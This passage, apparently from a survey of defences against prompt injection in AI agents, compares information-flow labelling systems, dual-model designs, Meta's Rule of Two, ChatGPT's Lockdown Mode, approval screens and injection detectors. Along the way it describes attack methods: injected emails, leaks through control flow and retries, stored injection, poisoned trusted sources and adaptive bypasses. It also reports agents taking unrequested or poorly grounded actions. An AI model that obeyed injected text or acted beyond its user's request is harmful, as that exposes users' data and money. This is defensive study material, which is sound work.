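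Costa and colleagues use these labels in two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision and all the arguments are trusted. It may send information only to people in that information's audience. The audience policy doesn't prevent injections, but it limits what they can leak.

Under the integrity policy, a single outside email would make an ordinary agent's whole conversation untrusted and block every consequential action after it. When a tool's result would lower the conversation's label, FIDES prevents this by storing the result in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. GitHub's gateway instead removes any item that falls below the minimum, so the agent can't use it even indirectly.

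FIDES hides only what it needs to. If an operator trusts an email's date but not its subject or body, the planner sees the date and a variable name in place of each of the other two. FIDES also labels a tool call separately from its arguments. A looser policy can therefore require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message, which lets the agent send a colleague a summary of outside mail. The summary may still be wrong. For example, Costa and colleagues describe an email that gets the model reading it to return an empty summary.

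### Why a yes-or-no answer carries less risk

Sometimes the planner can't choose its next step without information from the hidden text. If a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one, the planner needs that result to decide whether to create the event.

In FIDES, the planner can ask the reader that question and restrict the answer to yes or no. The software enforces the restriction while the reader generates its answer, so the reader can't output anything else. The planner checks the answer and, if it is yes, has the reader extract the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without seeing its contents.

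The attacker may be able to change the answer from no to yes, and so choose between two actions the planner was already considering, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to do something else. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three. Free text of 200 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can carry up to 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,300 bits. FIDES records the type of answer as part of the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block an untrusted sentence.

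If the planner uses the reader to check whether an email shows that the director approved a payment, a false yes may be all the attacker needs, even though it is only one bit. Short answers also add up, since 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities. The operator therefore has to consider both the length of the answer and what the agent will do with it.

### The results from 2025

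Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. A simpler defence, in which the model discards the tools it doesn't need before it starts, let 20 through. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent.

The two differed in how many tasks they could still complete. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, with a simple average over the four settings.

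| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

So FIDES recovered about eight of the 42 percentage points that the ordinary agent lost because of the checks. Part of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o sometimes confused the variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. A current model would probably make even fewer of these mistakes.

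A better model can't complete the tasks that the policy is supposed to block. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. Once the planner had read the file, the policy blocked the payment. Costa and colleagues count these as intended failures, but acting on such files is much of an accounts assistant's job. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of steps depended on data the agent had yet to read, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

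In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which outsiders could write, but left the amounts visible. GPT-4o treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. The benchmark counted the task as complete and the agent violated no policy, although a large payment is weak evidence of fraud.

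The result of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive under a trusted label. This is a fair test of whether the checks work when the labels are right, but it leaves out the mistakes an operator would make when labelling a real mailbox. The researchers also tested without the restriction to yes-or-no answers, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

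According to *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL's developers also reported strong AgentDojo results. But when Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks, it completed half as many with its policy checks on as with them off. A published success rate for either system is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the checks were on.

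### Forty harder cases

By late 2026, AgentDojo's original attacks had become too easy for current models to resist. Chang and colleagues paired each of the 40 office tasks with a randomly chosen attack and ran them on GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. No attack succeeded, with or without a defence, and the undefended model completed every task.

They then had another model rewrite the attacks to have three properties from their taxonomy. Each new attack applied only under a stated condition, concerned the same subject as the user's task, and changed only the content of an action or answer, not which actions the agent took. The same defences gave different results against the rewritten attacks.

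| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.6 Luna's own training | 17.5% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's behaviour with a run in which the user's task is masked | 20.0% |
| SecAlign-70B | Replaces the model with one trained to resist injection | 17.5% |
| DeBERTa detector | Screens text with a small classifier | 7.5% |
| PromptArmor | Has a language model find and remove injected instructions | 7.5% |
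| CaMeL | Separates planner from reader and checks each tool call | 2.5% |

CaMeL had the lowest rate but completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. The DeBERTa detector completed 40% and PromptArmor 90%.

These percentages come from only 40 cases. One attack got past CaMeL and three got past PromptArmor, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in completed tasks, 11 with CaMeL and 36 with PromptArmor, is very unlikely to be chance. Most operators would choose PromptArmor on this evidence alone, but it depends on a model recognising the attack, and these attackers did not adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues, in work that Dongol cites, got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The rewritten attacks were also an unfavourable test for CaMeL, because an attack that changes only content targets the values that the reader extracts.

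### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL fails at some tasks because it has to write the program first. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs software. The agent has to run the code, read the errors and revise its theory of the fault, often many times, and it can't know at the start what it will find. Restricted answers such as yes or no help, but someone has to think of the useful questions beforehand.

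Their own design has an Explore Agent, which reads everything but can't act, and a Safe Agent, which acts but can't read outside text. The Explore Agent follows the Safe Agent's progress and sends it a short hint about the next step. Because the two share most of their context, the hint only has to supply what the Safe Agent is missing. Software cuts off or blocks any hint above a fixed length. An injection detector also checks every hint.

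Hu and colleagues report high utility and resistance to injection on software repair and on AgentDojo. The security depends on their observation that attacks on the strongest models need a lot of text, so a short hint shouldn't be able to take over the Safe Agent. This is plausible for commands, but keeping hints short protects much less against false facts, because a Danish bank account number in international format has only 18 characters and would fit in almost any useful hint.

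### Leaks through control flow

A program's control flow is which steps it takes and in what order. Control flow can reveal a secret even if no message contains it. If the importer's assistant writes to a supplier only when the firm's bank balance is above £50,000, the supplier can learn something about the balance from receiving an email, even if the text doesn't mention it.

FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove that it can stop secret data from flowing directly into a message, but they accept that someone who observes the sequence of tool calls may learn a little from it. Preventing that completely would mean blocking almost every outgoing call after the agent had read anything private.

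CaMeL does track this kind of influence, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps. One involves steps that a program skips. For example, a program might set a marker to "yes" and change it to "no" if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change. CaMeL updates the marker's label only when a step changes the marker, so it still treats the marker as public, even though a "yes" now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email whenever the marker is "yes". Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s.

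The other gap is in the software around CaMeL, which retries after a failure and doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. One bit rarely matters, but an attacker who could keep the retries going would recover a 16-digit card number after about 54 attempts.

An outsider would find either gap hard to exploit. The planner writes the program from the user's request alone, so the attacker would normally need that program to happen to be exploitable. But the gaps mean that CaMeL's tracking falls short of a guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as the way errors redirect a program, make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

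Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents, called LLMbda, in which every step updates the labels. They proved a property called noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. If two runs differ only in their secrets, each public result is as likely in one as in the other, so the public results carry no information about the secrets. Similarly, changing only the untrusted text does not change how likely each trusted result is. The one exception is what an observer can learn from whether a run finishes.

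A useful agent sometimes has to act on outside text, so LLMbda lets a programmer declare a value trustworthy. Auditors can find these declarations in the program, and the researchers proved that they leave the confidentiality guarantee intact. A computer has checked the proofs, which cover the software that actually calls the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

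Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, objects that noninterference is too strict, because people often want their agents to disclose information. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary copy that has the same plan and the same checks but never obeys outside text. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn from it only what the copy would also reveal. Suppose Alice allows her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injection obtains her calendar, the agent is still relatively secure, because an honest meeting request would have obtained it too. If an injection obtains her password reset code, the agent is not relatively secure, because the copy would not have revealed it.

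Dongol's main theorem concerns agents that lose tools as they work. If, by the time the agent first reads outside text, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could use, then the content and order of the agent's messages reveal nothing extra. The proof, also checked by computer, assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection. Withdrawing the tools just before the agent reads a secret is too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

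The theorem doesn't cover timing. In one of Dongol's examples, a person approves the exact text of a reply, and an attacker uses an injection to try to send a secret instead. The software allows this only if the secret and the approved reply are identical, and the reply then goes out one step early. An attacker who can time the message therefore learns whether the two matched, which the message alone doesn't reveal.

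Withdrawing tools suits an agent that only summarises a stranger's email, but not the importer's assistant, which has to prepare a payment after reading the invoice. Dongol finds that in the dual-model pattern an injection can only corrupt the reader's answer, but the corrupted answer may depend on anything the planner sent with the question, including secrets. If the planner gives the reader both the supplier's email and the payment ledger and asks for a reply, an injection in the email could make the reader include ledger entries. An audience label on the ledger would stop the software from sending that reply.

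### When a poisoned source has a trusted label

All of these results assume that the labels are correct. Chang and colleagues also kept each source's trust status fixed in their 40 cases, so those cases can't show how much protection remains when a label is wrong.

FIDES doesn't hide trusted text, so an instruction planted in the importer's policy folder would reach the planner, which can call tools. Every label would be T, so the integrity policy would allow any tool call that followed. Only the model's own resistance to the instruction could then prevent an unauthorised payment. CaMeL's planner writes its program before anything opens the folder, so the planted instruction could not add a payment. But if CaMeL's policy accepted account numbers from the folder, it would accept a false one planted there.

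Audience labels can still limit the damage, depending on how the operator combines the two policies. If a message must satisfy both, the agent can't send ledger entries to a stranger, even when the planner has obeyed a colleague's hijacked email. Some systems use a looser rule so that users can share private files on purpose: an agent may send data to people outside its audience if the decision was based only on trusted text. But if the hijacked email is wrongly labelled as trusted, it meets that condition, and the agent can send the ledger out. Chang and colleagues conclude that a classifier that judges the text itself is still needed for insiders and mislabelled sources.

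A label can also start out right and get lost. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential forecast to memory and puts it in a report three days later. Labels that exist only while a session runs are gone by then. Cai and colleagues built a tool that reconstructs where the data came from using the agent's logs afterwards. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it scored 0.928 on a measure that combines missed flows and false alarms (1 is perfect), while a version of FIDES scored 0.522.

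That comparison is somewhat unfair because FIDES is meant to block actions, not to explain them later. Cai and colleagues also say that FIDES misses a case in which a poisoned search result changes which tool the agent calls. Under Costa and colleagues' rules, however, the conversation would become untrusted once the planner read that result, and the integrity policy would deny the call. The criticism that FIDES loses labels between sessions is better supported.

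*DualView* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this problem in agents such as OpenClaw that work on the user's own computer. Earlier dual-model defences replace untrusted text with symbols that the agent can refer to but not read. But they do this only within the agent's context, so text the agent saves and later reopens comes back as trusted content. Kim, Choi and colleagues call this stored injection.

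DualView keeps two views of the computer's contents. The agent sees symbols in place of untrusted text, while people see the original, according to *DualView*, an introduction from the developers' group, SNU CompSec at Seoul National University. Code attached to the agent's tools maintains both views as the agent reads and writes. If the importer's assistant saved its note on payment terms, the clerk could open it and read the supplier's statement about bank details. When the assistant opened the same note a month later, it would find a symbol in place of that statement. It could copy or forward the symbol but could not follow the text it replaced.

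Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, pursue the same goal differently, for agents that run commands on a computer. Their system stores each file's labels with the file, so the labels survive new sessions and still apply when a program reaches the file by a different path. It tracks which files a command opens and combines only their labels, so one stranger's document doesn't make everything else untrusted. None of 19 injection attacks succeeded, even when the researchers assumed the attacker fully controlled the model after the injection. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office-style task, but its task completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

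Both systems preserve the label the text had when it arrived. If the importer's policy labels all internal mail as trusted, and an attacker writes from the finance director's account, DualView would not replace the message with a symbol, and FLOWSH would save it to a file that stays labeled as trusted for as long as it exists.

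## Limits on access, sending and approval

Even a careful operator can mislabel a source, so some designs assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and they limit what it can do afterwards. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs. These include the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL's approach of writing a program in advance.

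### Four ways to narrow an agent's job

In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions but never receives the results. A customer service chatbot might send a customer a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings. An instruction hidden in the order record can't affect the model, because the model never reads the record. For the same reason, the chatbot can't answer a question about the order or use one result to choose its next step.

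A plan-then-execute agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step, though it can rewrite the email completely. The agent also can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected.

In map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each document, has no tools and can return only a restricted answer. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. For each file, one copy answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice, and another model then writes the email. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by sending a real invoice. The protection holds only if the model that writes the email attaches the files without reading them.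 Because each copy reads only one file, none can compare an invoice with the matching order.

With context minimisation, software deletes text from the context once the model has used it. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slips in an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software removes the request before the model writes its reply. This also helps an honest user who has pasted something from an attacker's website. But the pasted text can still distort the search, and the reply can't reflect details of the request that the search left out.

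The table shows a job that each pattern could do at the small importer.

| Pattern | Job | What a malicious email or invoice could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Open the right screen when the clerk asks for it | Mislead the clerk, who reads the invoice in person |
| Plan-then-execute | Prepare one payment and write to one supplier | Change the amount, the account number or the wording of the email |
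| Map-reduce | Sort a folder of attachments into invoices and other files | Get its own attachment sorted wrongly |
| Context minimisation | Look up a due date from an email that the clerk pasted in | Make the assistant look up the wrong invoice |

A pattern that the operator applies to everything the agent reads works the same way for a stranger's email as for one sent from the finance director's hijacked account.

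### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) leaves the design open and counts what the agent can do. It lists three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these three in a session, meaning a single context. If it needs all three, it should run only with a person approving its actions or with some other reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, whose third element is a way to send data out. [C] also covers other actions, such as deleting a file or making a payment.

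The importer's assistant has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' emails, can see the firm's records, and can send mail and prepare payments. The firm could remove any one of the three.

| Configuration | What the assistant does | Verdict if the firm is right about its sources | If the firm wrongly counts internal mail as trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| [AB] | Reads all mail and the payment ledger, and drafts payments and emails for the clerk to release | Allowed | Still allowed, unless the firm lets it email colleagues without a check |
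| [AC] | Reads new supplier mail in a separate mailbox and acknowledges it, with no access to the ledger or older mail | Allowed | Needs supervision if staff forward confidential mail to that mailbox |
| [BC] | Reads the ledger and internal mail, and sends emails and payments on its own | Allowed | Needs supervision, because it has all three properties |

The mistake does the most damage in the [BC] configuration. The assistant has the same tools and data as before, but an attacker who controls one employee's account can now reach both the ledger and the payment system, and no person checks the result.

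Meta's own example has this weakness. One version of its imaginary email assistant reads messages only from "trustworthy senders, such as close friends", but friends can forward text that other people wrote or lose control of their accounts. Before choosing [BC], an operator would need to know who could have written any part of the text in a source, and that is often more people than can send from it.

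An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it can search the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But if the assistant saves a note from a supplier's email in an [AB] session and reads it in a [BC] session, it bypasses the rule, because the second session then contains the supplier's untrusted text.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. It also acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

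### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a restriction of this kind, an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting became available in February to business, education and healthcare organisations on enterprise plans, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company designed it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most people.

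The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the changes.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web and may not show them in ordinary answers |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
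| Memory and conversation sharing | No change |
| Network access in Codex, the coding agent | No change |

These limits target the last step of data theft, when the data is sent out. EchoLeak worked because displaying an answer triggered a request to an attacker's server. When browsing is confined to stored pages, a model that has obeyed an attacker can't send data out by visiting a web address. Willison (2026) approves of the design because the limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also subvert. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attempt to extract data.

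Connected apps are harder to restrict. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any changes to them that conflict with its protections. In a managed company workspace, it doesn't turn every app off, and an administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against enabling any action whose effects an attacker could see. The public comment in GitLost was such an action.

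Lockdown Mode would not have prevented the false invoice amounts in Forcepoint's summaries, because an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's answer. It could even cause a small error at the importer, if the clerk looked up today's exchange rate and got last week's from a stored page. Users on personal accounts can also switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and someone in a hurry will be tempted to do so.

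A flaw in the software that enforces these restrictions can let an attacker bypass them. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. OpenAI has since blocked that method.

### What reviewers miss

When an agent needs more power than these limits allow, the usual solution is to have a person approve its actions. That person needs to see the facts that make an action dangerous, but forged metadata can hide those facts even from a careful reader. The person also needs to still be paying attention when the dangerous request arrives.

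Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval screen matters. In one of their examples, which would suit the importer, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. An injected vendor note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and the request is forbidden only because the agent put raw invoice rows in the file several steps earlier.

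Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
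| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly went with fewer unsafe approvals, but the benefit of the consequence statement is less certain. The adjusted estimate is an improvement of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The statement also has to be correct, and the monitoring software that would produce it in practice missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test.

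These volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, because half the requests were unsafe. In an office, a reviewer may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one arrives. As harmless requests pile up, people stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for approval. Partway through sessions with 1,053 paid software testers, the research firm running the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same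 commands (89%). The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the set-up probably favoured the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. The decline over a session may partly reflect differences between people, since those who click without reading also get through more prompts. A plainly destructive command is also easier for a classifier to recognise than a payment of the right amount to the wrong account.

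Still, even allowing for these objections, a catch rate of 13.6% is too low for approval to be a main defence. Users' ordinary behaviour is consistent with this conclusion. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which could simply mean that nearly all the prompts are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they do seem to push back when they have an opinion about the question.

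*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents that damaged or mishandled files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't tell the user what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns vendors against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

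Asking users for approval less often isn't enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the seven.

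The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. People who had no rules approved 40%. The few "never" rules did work, blocking 31 actions without anyone having to notice them. Yan's assistant was overeager and had not read an injection, and some users would welcome one of its unrequested actions, a call to confirm a flight. The study is therefore better evidence about unrequested help than about attacks.

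This suggests that the importer should require few approvals and give the clerk good information for each one. The clerk could approve each payment on a screen that shows the account number from the payment system and flags it if it differs from the last one used for that supplier. An assistant that can't see the ledger could send routine acknowledgements without approval.

### Detectors that screen incoming text

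Operators can also try to remove injections before the model reads them, whatever label the source has.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time with no defence. A conventional detector reduced this to about 8% but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83% to 41%. Their own "sanitizer", a language model that rewrites each tool result without the suspicious parts, stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 74% of ordinary tasks.

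In AgentDojo's Slack setting, the sanitizer's failure rate rose from 0% to 30% as Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved from the standard attacks to new ones, and finally to attacks that a model refined with knowledge of the defence. PromptArmor, the detector that left the agent most useful in the test with GPT-5.6 Luna, let 75.5% of attacks through. The researchers conclude that the existing benchmarks are too easy.

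A detector's contribution is harder to see with newer models. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times per model. No attack succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode, which also screens incoming text. But without any of these safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was less resistant, and its automatic review made a larger difference, reducing successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%.

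### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

A fixed rule, such as one that allows payments only to registered suppliers, produces the same result however persuasive an email is, and an auditor can read the rule. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) say that designers should use such rules wherever they are sufficient, but argue that agents with open-ended jobs also need a model to make some security decisions.

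Their first reason is that rules written in advance often block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. One of CaMeL's payment rules for AgentDojo accepts a recipient only if the name came from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill in an email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details are in the bill. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for a bouquet, the rule checks that the money goes to Joe but doesn't check the amount, so a web page with a false price could inflate the payment.

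Fixed plans have a similar problem, as CaMeL's difficulty with software repairs showed. Suppose an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has moved to a new address. A useful agent would look up the new address and change its plan, but outside text would then have influenced its actions. It is hard to check with ordinary code whether the new address belongs to the same service or to an attacker. Xiang and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require this kind of change, which helps explain why rigid designs do well on the benchmark.

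An attacker can also mislead a model that acts as judge, so the proposal is to restrict what the judge reads and decides. In the billing example, the judge would receive the user's task, the old step and the proposed new step, but not the web page that prompted the change. It would decide only whether the change fits the task.

Another proposal is to have the agent list each instruction it intends to follow, so that software can trace the instruction to its source. The system could then block instructions from outside, ask the user about them, or send them to the judge. This would make the agent's behaviour easier to audit, but matching words to a source may fail if the agent paraphrases. The system would also treat an instruction from a colleague's hijacked email account as internal, and the list would omit a false account number because it isn't an instruction.

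Xiang and colleagues accept that a defence that relies on a model's judgement can't be guaranteed to work. They would settle for a system that defeats crude attacks and makes others difficult, and they point out that human assistants also fall for phishing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead accept a less general system in return for firmer protection. Which approach is better depends mostly on whether someone can describe the job in advance. Paying invoices is repetitive enough for fixed rules, such as limits on recipients and amounts, but finding out why a computer system crashed is not.

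Some decisions need a person, no matter how good the model is. If a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the agent ask such questions at the start, when one answer can settle many later steps, so that it interrupts the user less often.

They also ask whether a model that notices an instruction hidden in an invoice, and correctly refuses to follow it, should still use its amount and due date. They think it probably shouldn't in many settings. Most tests of injection don't cover this question. At the importer, a fixed rule could take the decision away from the assistant by sending the whole invoice to the clerk, who can phone the supplier.
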